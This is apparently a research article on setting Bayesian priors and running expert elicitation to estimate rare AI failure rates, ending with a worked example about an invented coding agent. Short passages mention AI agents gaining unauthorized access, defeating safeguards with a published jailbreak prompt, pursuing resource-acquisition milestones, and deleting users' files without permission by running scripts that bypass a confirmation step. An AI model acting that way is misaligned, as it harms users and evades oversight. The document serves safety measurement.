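Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for aircraft systems. They calculated the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean ones:

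P(no failure in t more hours) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a.

With the flat prior, a = 1 and b = 0, this is t₀/(t₀ + t), which equals ½ when t = t₀. A clean record therefore gives an even chance of another clean period of the same length. To expect a billion hours with even odds, an observer with no other knowledge would need a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. (With the Jeffreys prior, the even chance is for a period three times as long, which hardly helps.)

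They then asked what prior would make a short test sufficient. Suppose an observer wants a 50% chance that a system will survive a million hours after a failure-free test of only a thousand hours. A Gamma(0.11, 837.2) prior achieves this, but even before the test it gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to only 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

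*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs doesn't help much. For one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

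AI developers can run many copies of a model cheaply, so they may be able to afford 30 million simulated conversations. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 review of their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. For example, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

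### What could justify a stronger prior?

One reply to the classic argument is that engineers have evidence beyond the test results, because they know how they built the system and how similar systems turned out. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence but consider it much weaker than people assume.

If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with a flat prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last four models all met the target failure rate, the fifth would have a 5/6 chance, or 83%, of meeting it too. This assumes that the new model is similar enough to the old ones and that the company knows the old ones met the target. If the target is one failure in 10 million conversations, the company would need tens of millions of conversations without a failure from each old model to know this.

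Mathematical proof is another source of confidence for ordinary software, although a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Large machine-learning systems are much harder to prove correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers of autonomous vehicles could get around this by adding simpler safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a fixed rule that prevents the model from sending payments, but no such rule can recognize every form of deception.

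Companies can also avoid needing such a strong claim. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear industry guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. A safety team could put a similar limit on its experts' priors.

### Experts who have already seen the clean tests

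An expert's confidence may come from the same tests that the analyst plans to use. EPRI's *Probability of Safety Valve Failure-to-Reseat Following Steam and Liquid Relief* (2004) shows how this can happen. EPRI, a research organization for the US electricity industry, asked five experts about valves that open to release pressure from a nuclear reactor's cooling system but may then fail to close.

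The experts had very little data. In 56 tests with steam alone, there were apparently no failures once engineers had excluded valves with poor settings. The experts also saw several statistical estimates based on these tests. Each assumed between 0.1 and 1 imaginary failures, which gave failure probabilities from 0.18% to 1.8%.

EPRI then asked the experts how many of 1,000 hypothetical valves would fail to close. For the first release of steam through a short pipe, the five experts' best estimates were 0.6, 1, 3, 3 and 7, an average of 2.9 per 1,000, or 0.29%. This is within the range the experts had just seen. EPRI admits that experts are reluctant to move far from test results, even when the evidence is thin, so this agreement doesn't confirm the statistical estimates or the experts' answers.

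EPRI recommends treating the experts' averaged low and high estimates, 0.78 and 8.1 failures per 1,000, as the 5th and 95th percentiles. A gamma prior with those percentiles is equivalent to a little over 2 failures in roughly 700 tests, more than ten times as many as the 56 steam tests. The experts' knowledge of valve design and maintenance may justify some extra weight, but nothing in the study shows that it justifies the weight of more than 600 tests.

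If an analyst updated this prior with the 56 clean tests, those tests would count twice. EPRI advises against updating its results even with a plant's own experience. A safety team can reduce the double counting by asking its experts for forecasts before showing them the test results. If the experts have already seen the results, the analyst should leave those tests out of the update.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

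A gamma prior requires an expert to have an opinion about every possible failure rate. Many experts can defend only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in a billion." Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those beliefs. The analyst considers every prior consistent with them, updates each with the data, and reports the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the expert's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and suppose the company wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding bound. To find the worst prior for a clean record, the analyst places the favourable probability, θ, at ε. This is the highest failure probability the expert's belief allows, so it makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good system. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where a clean record is most likely for a system that misses the target. After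 n clean trials, the confidence that the target has been met is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, for small probabilities,

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles. They calculated how many miles the vehicles would have to drive without a fatal accident to give 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The expert believed the vehicles were at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The vehicles would need to drive 69 million miles if confidence in this belief was 90%, and 476 million if it was 10%. The 3/n rule, which an earlier RAND Corporation study had used, gives 275 million miles.

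The next table applies the formula to a failure that is tolerable once in 10 million conversations. The expert believes the failure happens at most once in a billion.

| Expert's confidence | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | none |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 60% | 26 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 10% | 52 million |

An expert who is 90% confident reduces the testing the team needs by about three quarters, while one who is 50% confident doesn't reduce it at all. The method protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an overconfident expert. If an expert says 90% when only 60% is justified, the team would run less than a third of the tests it needs. If the expert says 95%, the team would run none.

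The expert's belief also has to be stricter than the claim. If the expert is 90% confident that the failure happens at most once in 10 million conversations, and the target is the same rate, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however many conversations pass without a failure. The worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at the target and the other 10% just above it, and any failure-free record is almost equally likely at either rate. Claims stricter than the expert's bound get no support.

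When no failure has been observed, most of the apparent evidence for reliability can come from the smooth shape of the prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started with a uniform prior on the failure probability, which requires 4,602 failure-free trials to give a 99% chance of passing the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges and assumed the worst case within each. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 trials, depending on where they divided the ranges.

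The worst-case prior also depends on the question, so the analyst has to find it again for each one. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is cautious for the claim "the rate is below p" can be too optimistic for another quantity, such as the expected number of accidents.

If an expert is 90% sure that a failure is impossible and has no other beliefs about its rate, then after a clean record of any length, the worst-case chance of going as long again without a failure is about 97%. This is much better than Littlewood and Strigini's even odds, but one failure reduces the worst-case chance to zero. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so it is hard to believe that any bad reply is impossible. The claim is more plausible for an agent on a computer, if the computer is really disconnected from the internet. In Anthropic's four unauthorized-access incidents, a misconfiguration had left the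 internet connection on.

Published uses for AI mostly concern vehicles and image or data classifiers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for staged deployment, in which a company limits early risk while a clean record builds confidence in further use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial weight to a vehicle's clean record from one environment when assessing the vehicle in another. For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ranges of probabilities, a related approach.

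### Precursors and near misses

A safety team may have no failures to count but many precursors, events that have to happen before the failure can. For example, an AI agent might have to obtain a password it was not given before it can break into another company's system. A near miss is a precursor that almost led to harm. If r is the rate of precursors and q is the chance that one leads to the failure, the failure rate is

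λ = r · q.

Experts can forecast r, and the team can soon check their forecasts against real counts. The link, q, needs a separate judgement, and accurate forecasts of precursors don't show that an expert is right about q.

Counting precursors doesn't improve the bound by itself. Suppose the team finds 40 precursors in 10 million conversations, a rate of 4 per million, and no failures. Since none of the 40 precursors led to a failure, the upper bound for q, the probability that a precursor leads to a failure, is 3/40, or 7.5%. Multiplying the precursor rate by this bound gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 10 million conversations, the same as the 3/n rule gives without the precursors.

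The improvement has to come from knowing more about how often a precursor leads to a failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that an unsafe state leads to a catastrophic failure less than once in 1,000 times. With 4 precursors per million conversations, the same belief about precursors would put the failure rate below 1 in 250 million. But without other knowledge, the team would need to see about 2,300 harmless precursors to be that confident, and it has seen 40.

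The team could also create the precursor deliberately, for instance by giving the agent a password and watching what it does. To show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million, the team has to show that q is at most 0.1/4, or 2.5%. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 120 tests without a failure, or somewhat more to allow for uncertainty in the precursor rate, compared with 30 million conversations if the team tests the failure rate directly. However, the staged situations have to resemble the real ones, and the calculation misses any failure that can happen without the precursor.

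*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies AI agents that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources. It shows that the same test record can support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt.

Suppose a task has three milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds 10% of the time, and the agent can make 30 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs three successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 2.5%. If it keeps its progress, it needs any three successes, and its chance is about 59%. Forecasts of the success rate at each milestone don't capture this difference, so the analyst also has to ask how much progress the agent keeps after a failure.

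## What happens when the data contradict the forecast or the system changes?

A system may fail far more or far less often than the expert predicted. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict when the observed data would have been very surprising under the prior. Gamma and beta priors handle it badly because the posterior estimate falls between the forecast and the observed failure rate, with no sign that the two disagree.

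### An average that hides the disagreement

The chatbot expert's prior is worth 5 failures in 50,000 turns. If the next 50,000 turns produce 20 failures, the posterior's 90% interval excludes both the expert's forecast and the observed rate. Another expert's prior might be worth 12 failures in 50,000 turns, and the next 50,000 turns might produce 13. That forecast would be nearly perfect, but the posterior would be the same as the first expert's, worth 25 failures in 100,000 turns.

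For the first expert, the relative standard deviation falls from 45% to 20% because each observed failure adds one to *a*. The estimate therefore looks more certain the further the number of failures exceeds the forecast.

*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems Under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) gives an example in which an engineer expects components to last 9 weeks on average, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of two observed lifetimes. Two components then fail after 1 week and 2 weeks. The estimated average falls to 6.4 weeks, while the estimate from the two failures alone would be about 1.4 weeks. Walter and Coolen report that the standard deviation of the model's scale parameter falls from 146 to 61. The standard formula for their distribution gives a larger proportional fall, from 103 to 30. The posterior would have been almost the same if the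 engineer had expected 7 weeks and the components had lasted 6 and 7.

### Checking the forecast against the count

The prior predictive distribution can reveal the conflict, because it gives the probability of every possible count before the data arrive. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, developed the usual check. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all counts that were no more likely than the observed one:

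p = P(p(X) ≤ p(x)),

where p(x) is the predicted probability of the observed count and X is a count drawn from the same distribution. A small p means that the count was surprising. The table shows the result for the chatbot expert if failures arrive at 40 per 100,000 turns.

| Turns observed | Failures expected | Failures observed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 3% |
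| 20,000 | 2 | 8 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.08% |

After 5,000 turns, when the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert, the check can't yet tell a bad forecast from bad luck. By 50,000 turns there is little doubt. (The French operator's forecast, which implied at most 0.9 failures where ten occurred, is a real case of conflict.)

A small p can also mean that the model is wrong. Evans and Moshonov distinguish this problem from a bad prior because enough data can overcome a bad prior, but an analyst can fix a bad model only by changing it. If one user caused 16 of the 20 failures by resending a prompt, the failures aren't independent, as the model assumes, and the expert may have been right about the rate. The analyst should look for such clusters before concluding that the forecast was wrong.

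Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, propose a different check, which tests whether the data changed the expert's beliefs more than the prior predicted. For binomial data with a uniform prior, one version reports a conflict whenever the number of failures is close to zero or close to the number of trials. When failures are rare, the count is nearly always close to zero, so Evans and Moshonov's check, which never reports a conflict with a uniform prior, seems safer.

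Reimherr and colleagues repeatedly draw small samples from the record to see how the prior's value changes as data accumulate. At each sample size, they calculate how many observations the prior adds or takes away. A roughly constant number is reassuring, while a number that keeps falling is a sign of conflict between the prior and the data.

None of these checks can show that an expert is too optimistic about a failure nobody has seen. If the expert expects 0.1 failures in the next year, zero is the most likely count, so a year without failures gives p = 100% whether the forecast was right or the staff were lucky. A weak prior also passes easily, because it allows for a wide range of counts. After the discount factor of 12 for overconfidence, the chatbot expert's prior gives p = 6% for the 20 failures. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014)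 warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict with the data and still bias the analysis.

### Priors that react to a conflict

The simplest response is to weaken the prior until the conflict disappears. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) does this by lowering the weight of a prior for the probabilities of several outcomes. An analyst who does this after seeing the data could keep adjusting until the answer looked right. To prevent that, *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of weaker priors in advance and moving along it only as far as necessary. For the 20 failures, priors worth 5, 2, 1 and 0.42 failures, all with the same mean, give p = 0.08%, 0.8%, 2.6% and 6%. With a cut-off of 5%, the analyst would use the prior worth 0.42 failures.

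Other methods build the reaction into the prior, so the analyst doesn't have to step in.

**A set of priors.** Walter and Coolen replace the single prior with a whole set, covering a range of means and a range of equivalent sample sizes. The analyst updates every prior in the set and reports the range of results. For a gamma prior, let the mean run from y₁ to y₂ and the equivalent exposure from b₁ to b₂. After x failures in exposure t, the posterior means cover a range of width

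b₂(y₂ − y₁)/(b₂ + t) + D · t(b₂ − b₁)/[(b₁ + t)(b₂ + t)],

where D is the distance from the observed rate, x/t, to the nearest mean in the set. (This is the gamma version of a formula for binomial data in Walter and Coolen's *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016).) The second term is zero if the observed rate lies inside the expert's range, and it grows as the conflict gets worse.

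Suppose the chatbot expert's mean lies between 8 and 12 failures per 100,000 turns and the opinion counts as much as 10,000 to 50,000 observed turns. After 5 failures in 50,000 turns, the posterior means run from 9 to 11 per 100,000. After 20 failures, they run from 24 to 35. With the size fixed at 50,000 turns, the range would be 2 wide in both cases, so it widens when the data contradict the forecast only because the size can vary. A range of sizes also suits experts whose answers don't determine a single size. However, the team gets a range instead of a single estimate, which may not settle a decision.

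**A mixture.** The analyst can combine the expert's prior with a vague one, giving the vague part a weight w. Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, interpret w as the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new case. Bayes' rule then updates the weight to

w′ = w · m_V / [w · m_V + (1 − w) · m_E],

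where m_V and m_E are the probabilities that the vague prior and the expert's prior gave to the observed count.

Suppose the vague part of the prior is worth half a failure in 5,000 turns and starts with a weight of w = 20%. The 20 failures had a probability of 0.03% under the expert's prior and 0.56% under the vague prior, so the vague part's weight rises to 82%. The posterior mean is then 35 failures per 100,000 turns. If there had been only 5 failures, as the expert expected, the vague part's weight would have fallen to 9%.

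The result depends on how vague the second part is. The wider the range of rates it covers, the less probability it gives to any particular count. Suppose the 50,000 turns contain 12 failures, more than twice the expert's forecast. The weight of the vague part rises from 20% to 22%. But if the vague part is worth half a failure in only 50 turns, its weight falls to 8%, so the expert's part gains weight even though the data conflict with the forecast.

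Weber and colleagues tested a mixture prior on the design of the secukinumab trial, where eight earlier trials supplied the prior for the placebo group. They calculated how often the trial would wrongly declare the drug better when both groups had the same true response rate. At a rate of 25%, close to the earlier results, this would happen about 2% of the time with or without the mixture's vague part. At 75%, it would happen 60% of the time with the original prior and 17% with the mixture.

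**A power prior.** The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described this method in 2000. The analyst raises the probability of the past data to a power δ between 0 and 1. For Poisson failures,

(λ^x · e^(−λt))^δ = λ^(δx) · e^(−δλt),

so each past failure counts as δ failures and each past turn as δ turns. With δ = 0.05, a record of 200 failures in 500,000 turns becomes 10 failures in 25,000. Applied to an expert's imaginary data, a power of 1/12 is the same as a discount factor of 12. A fixed power doesn't react to conflict at all. It limits the damage by making the prior weaker in every case, including those where the expert is right.

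The next table compares the methods after 50,000 turns, with posterior means per 100,000 turns and 90% intervals in brackets. For the set of priors, the interval covers the intervals from every prior in the set.

| Prior | 5 failures (as forecast) | 20 failures (conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's prior alone | 10 (5.4 to 15.7) | 25 (17 to 34) |
| Set of priors | 9 to 11 (4.1 to 18.0) | 24 to 35 (17 to 49) |
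| Mixture, w = 20% | 10 (5.3 to 15.9) | 35 (21 to 51) |
| Power prior, δ = 1/12 | 10 (4.1 to 17.9) | 38 (25 to 52) |

All three alternatives include the true rate of 40 when the forecast is wrong. The mixture does almost no harm when the forecast is right, so it looks like the best default for failures that a team can count. It helps much less when there are few data. After 2 failures in 5,000 turns, the vague part still has a weight of only 18%.

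### When past failures stop being a guide

All of these methods assume that imaginary, past and future failures are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, so a failure from last year counts as much as one from yesterday when predicting next month's failures. A new model version breaks this assumption, and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a new tool or a new group of users can break it too. OpenAI's failure rates drifted during deployment even without a new version.

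Attackers deliberately break the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Suppose a chatbot produces 20 failures in its first million turns, a rate of 2 per 100,000. Then someone publishes a prompt that defeats its safeguards, and the next 100,000 turns contain 60 failures. Pooling all the data gives a rate of 7.3 per 100,000, when the current rate is about 60. The first million turns accurately measured the failure rate only for attackers who didn't have the prompt. No choice of prior fixes this, because the model still treats both periods as having the same rate.

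For planned changes, a team can discount the old record at each release. The simplest way is to multiply the old counts by a fixed fraction, called a power, but this doesn't work well across categories because common failures keep a much stronger prior than rare ones. In 700,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would produce about 26 failures related to self-harm and 2,256 fabricated facts. A power of 0.1 would leave a prior equivalent to 2.6 failures for self-harm and 226 for fabrication, but there is no reason to think the next model's fabrication rate is that predictable.

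It makes more sense to add the uncertainty that the release creates. If the old rate is known with the precision of *a* failures, and rates typically change between releases by τ on the log scale, the variances add:

1/a′ = 1/a + τ².

Reusing GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 gave an error of 0.76. If τ is set to that value, the prior for the next model carries the weight of 1.6 failures for self-harm and 1.7 for fabricated facts. For the chatbot attacked with the published prompt, a prior with the weight of 1.7 failures at the old rate would have given an estimate of about 33 failures per 100,000 instead of 7.3.

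A hierarchical model treats the log failure rates of successive versions as draws from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation, τ, are unknown. It estimates τ from the record instead of from one pair of releases. The prior for the next version is the predicted distribution of the next draw. Weber and colleagues use this structure for clinical trials, with trials in place of versions.

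Suppose four versions had well-measured rates of 20, 30, 45 and 25 per 100,000 turns. Averaging on the log scale gives 28.7 per 100,000, and the estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the log rates across versions, is 0.34. If τ were known to be 0.34, the prior for the fifth version would carry about as much information as 7 observed failures. Because four versions give only a rough estimate of τ, the 90% interval for the fifth version's rate runs from about 12 to 71 per 100,000, and the prior carries about as much information as 3 failures.

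More versions would improve the estimate of τ, but slowly. Even with eight trials, Weber and colleagues got a 95% interval for τ of 0.04 to 0.87. They warn that with fewer than five trials, the prior for τ becomes crucial. A safety team will often have fewer than five versions, so it might ask its experts how much failure rates usually change from one release to the next.

The hierarchical model assumes that versions are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming that failures are exchangeable but can still be wrong. A minor update and a release that lets the chatbot control a computer are not draws from the same distribution, and if the chatbot improved steadily over four versions, their order would be informative. The team can add a vague component to the prior, weighted by w, the probability that this release is unlike the earlier ones. It can also leave out each old version in turn and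 check whether the others predict its rate. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes this kind of check as a way to avoid using the same data twice, though it can require a lot of computation.

### Starting priors in continual risk estimation

Some recent proposals would update an estimate of AI risk after every interaction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a system that monitors an AI's inputs and outputs and maintains separate probability distributions for the risks from the AI's datasets, hardware and model. If a risk rating passes a set limit, the system intervenes, for example by blocking an unreliable source of documents.

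Banerjee and Raju base the starting priors on qualitative evidence. For datasets, this includes where the data came from and whether they contain harmful content, which Banerjee and Raju compare to a board giving films an age rating. The evidence also includes the hardware's computing power and memory, the model's robustness, and how well people can interpret the model. They give no rule for turning this evidence into a distribution and state no equivalent sample size. When knowledge is weak, they recommend using diffuse priors and checking how much the choice of prior matters.

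Banerjee and Raju illustrate the system with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant replies that a combination of two drugs needs no special review. CENTRY had given this type of confident answer a 4% probability, so it is surprising enough to trigger an investigation. But if the 4% is accurate, answers of this type would trigger 4,000 investigations per 100,000 such queries even when nothing had changed. Banerjee and Raju caution that surprise is not itself a sign of risk.

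CENTRY then estimates a 97.7% probability of elevated dataset risk and restricts the assistant's sources. The probability drops to about 2% before the assistant answers another question, solely because of an assumption about how well the restriction works. A team that lowered its forecast after a fix would be making the same kind of assumption, and would need failure counts from after the fix to test it.

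Banerjee and Raju make clear that all the numbers in the example are invented. They have proved many guarantees about the system, including limits on the probability of exceeding a risk budget, but these depend on conditions, such as well-calibrated probabilities, that would have to be established for each deployment. They have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally, and they describe constructing informative priors for real AI systems as an open research problem.

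## How would a safety team carry out the procedure?

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's computer. The old version sometimes deleted users' files without permission. The new one is supposed to ask first, and the safety team wants a prior for how often it will still delete files without permission. This agent, its experts and all the numbers about them are invented, but the steps draw on published guidance.

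The company will release the new version to a limited group of users for a month. It will then extend the release to everyone if the estimated failure rate is below 2.5 per 100,000 sessions.

The team should first check whether it needs experts. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) tells US nuclear analysts to use elicitation only when a question matters to the risk estimate and can't be answered from existing data. The old agent had 60 failures in 3 million sessions, or 2 per 100,000, but the new confirmation step may have changed the rate.

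A simulation wouldn't settle the question either. Williams and colleagues replayed roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff with a new model, using a language model to imitate the results of commands so that the new model couldn't damage live systems. The best version was so realistic that when another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. But if failures occur once per 100,000 sessions, 120,000 sessions would contain only about one failure.

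### Define the failure and the exposure

The team counts a session as a failure if the agent deletes or overwrites a file that existed before the session without the user's request or approval. Temporary files that the agent created don't count. A session with forty deleted files counts as one failure, which removes one source of clustering. If the user restores the file from a backup and loses nothing, the session is still a failure, though it may not be an incident.

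Software logs every deletion, and an automated grader with fixed instructions compares the log with what the user asked for. Staff check every session the grader flags. To estimate how many failures this process misses, the team plants unauthorized deletions in 200 test sessions. The process catches 190, so the measured rate is probably about 5% too low. The forecasts and counts below refer to confirmed failures.

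The exposure is the first 2 million sessions with the new version. If the team asked about the first three months instead, the experts would also have to guess how many people will use the agent.

### Write the questions

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, recommends asking experts about something observable and preferably familiar, in defined units. The team's main question is: "In the first 2 million sessions with the new version, how many failures will reviewers confirm?"

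The interviewer asks for the lowest and highest plausible counts first, then the median and quartiles. Hicks and colleagues use this order because people who start with a central value tend to stay too close to it. They also suggest checking the median by having the expert adjust it until they would be equally happy to bet that the count falls above or below it.

The IDEA protocol's four questions ask for a range, a best estimate and a confidence level, which isn't enough information to fit a prior. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) notes that a "best estimate" could be a mean, median or mode. The questions also don't establish how the remaining probability is split above and below the range. Boring and colleagues ask for a median and a 95th percentile, or a "typical case" and a "worst case" if the expert is unfamiliar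 with percentiles. The safety team should avoid "worst case", because one expert might take it to mean a 1-in-20 chance and another a 1-in-1,000 chance.

The team also writes 20 calibration questions about more common failures of the old version, such as "In how many of the next 100,000 sessions will the agent edit a file outside the project folder?" The team needs the answers before the release because it will use them to choose the discount factor. It should also write a few spare questions in case some can't be scored. Hemming and colleagues asked 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef but could not score one, about stranded turtles, because the data collection and reporting methods changed during the survey.

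Before the interviews, the team tries out the questions on a knowledgeable colleague who won't give a forecast. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) list piloting as one of the steps in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on elicitation in health care.

### Collect, discuss and revise the forecasts

The team recruits six experts: two safety researchers, two engineers who built the agent, a support staff member and an outside security specialist. The engineers have a stake in the release, which could cause what Soares and colleagues call motivational bias. The team records each expert's stake in the decision and chooses an analyst who doesn't report to the manager responsible for the release.

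Every expert receives the same written information, including the old version's failure rate, a description of the confirmation step and the counting rule. They also practice stating probabilities. Boring and colleagues leave out this training because they think the benefit is too small for the time it takes, but the EFSA guidance requires at least basic training.

In each interview, the expert explains the problem back to the analyst and gives reasons before any numbers. This order is meant to avoid pressing people for numbers too early, which Boring and colleagues say caused problems in past studies. The analyst converts each expert's quartiles into a mean and standard deviation.

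| Expert | First forecast | Revised forecast | Revised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| D | 400 | 20 | 7 |
| E | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| F | 45 | 30 | 11 |

The nuclear guideline calls for a group discussion if the estimates differ by more than a factor of three, and these differ by a factor of 50. The analyst shows the group all six forecasts without names. During the discussion, the group learns that Expert D had included temporary files. Expert A raises their forecast after the security specialist points out that the agent can overwrite files by running a script, which might not trigger the confirmation step. All six then answer again in private.

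Misunderstandings like Expert D's are common. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found that two of the 14 questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies collecting the data had reviewed them. One participant also realized during the discussion that an estimate of 60 for starfish density should have been 0.6 (the correct answer was 0.14).

### Pool the forecasts and fit the prior

The analyst pools the six revised distributions with equal weight. Their mean is 20 failures. The average of the experts' variances is 58.3 and the variance between their means is 41.7, so the pooled variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The formula for fitting a gamma prior to a forecast count then gives

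a = 20²/(100 − 20) = 5 and b = 20 × 2,000,000/(100 − 20) = 500,000.

The prior is Gamma(5, 500,000), which is equivalent to 5 failures in 500,000 sessions. If the analyst had instead fitted a prior to each expert's forecast and added the equivalent sample sizes, the total would have been about 78 failures in 8.6 million sessions. The experts have all read the same information, so their forecasts don't justify that much weight.

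The analyst then tells the experts that the fitted prior implies about a 5% chance of 6 or fewer failures in the 2 million sessions and about a 5% chance of 39 or more. If that seems wrong to them, the analyst revisits their answers.

This check can catch serious errors. In a worked example by Hicks and colleagues, an analyst expects a median of 13 faulty items per 1,000, but the fitted prior, Beta(0.80, 3.65), has a median of about 130 per 1,000. The parameters fit the analyst's answers if the distribution runs from 0 to 0.1, but Hicks and colleagues apply them to a range from 0 to 1 and then use the wrong prior to decide how many items to inspect.

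The spreadsheet in the nuclear guideline has a different error. It sets (a − 1)/(a + b − 2) equal to the expert's median, but this is the formula for the mode of a beta distribution. For rare failures the mode is lower than the median, so the fitted prior's median is higher than the expert's.

### Discount the prior and record it

The pooled 90% intervals contained the answers to 11 of the 20 calibration questions, or 55%. The team scores the pooled intervals because pooling may already have corrected some of the individual experts' overconfidence. A hit rate of 55% implies a discount factor of 4.7, which the team rounds to 5. The prior becomes Gamma(1, 100,000), and its mean is still 1 failure per 100,000 sessions.

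If the team had widened the forecast before fitting the prior, it would have got almost the same result, 0.83 failures in 83,000 sessions. The number of calibration questions matters more. With 11 hits out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 32% to 77%, which corresponds to discount factors from about 16 down to 2.

Before the release, the team records the prior, the counting rule, the grader's instructions and the rule for extending the release. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) asks drug companies to specify and justify the prior in advance. It also suggests that deciding how to use earlier trials before seeing their results can help. For the safety team, this would mean choosing the discount formula before the answers to the calibration questions arrive.

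The guidance also recommends simulating what would happen if the data contradicted the prior. Before the release, the team can do this by calculating the estimates it would get from several possible counts. After seeing the results, it may decide to use a mixture prior instead of a fixed discount.

If the team changes a recorded forecast, it should keep both versions. Williams and colleagues report separate results for their first forecasts, their revised forecasts and a final analysis with errors corrected.

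### Update the prior after the first month

In the first month, reviewers confirm 18 failures in 600,000 sessions, an observed rate of 3 per 100,000. The analyst adds 18 to the prior's failures and 600,000 to its exposure. The table also shows what the estimates would have been if reviewers had confirmed no failures that month. All rates are per 100,000 sessions.

| Prior | Mean after 18 failures | 90% interval | Mean after no failures | 95% upper limit after no failures |
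|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted: 5 in 500,000 | 2.09 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Discounted: 1 in 100,000 | 2.71 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Jeffreys: ½ in 0 | 3.08 | 2.0 to 4.3 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Both of the experts' priors predicted 6 failures in 600,000 sessions, but with different uncertainty. The variance of the undiscounted forecast is

6 × (1 + 600,000/500,000) = 13.2,

so its standard deviation is 3.6. The observed count is more than three standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of 18 or more failures was only 0.7%. This is a clear conflict. With the discounted prior, the variance is 6 × (1 + 600,000/100,000) = 42 and the standard deviation is 6.5. The chance of 18 or more was then about 6%, so the count is surprising but not extraordinary.

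The team should look for the cause before relying on any of these estimates. It finds that the 18 failures came from 17 different users, so one person repeating a prompt can't explain them. In 14 of the sessions, the agent had overwritten files by running a script, as the security specialist had feared. The experts had apparently trusted the confirmation step too much.

If the agent stays the same, the discounted posterior, Gamma(19, 700,000), becomes the prior for the second month. If the engineers extend the confirmation step to cover scripts, the 14 failures are no longer a good guide to the failure rate, and the team would need a new forecast or a further discount.

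### Why is the confident prior more cautious after a month without failures?

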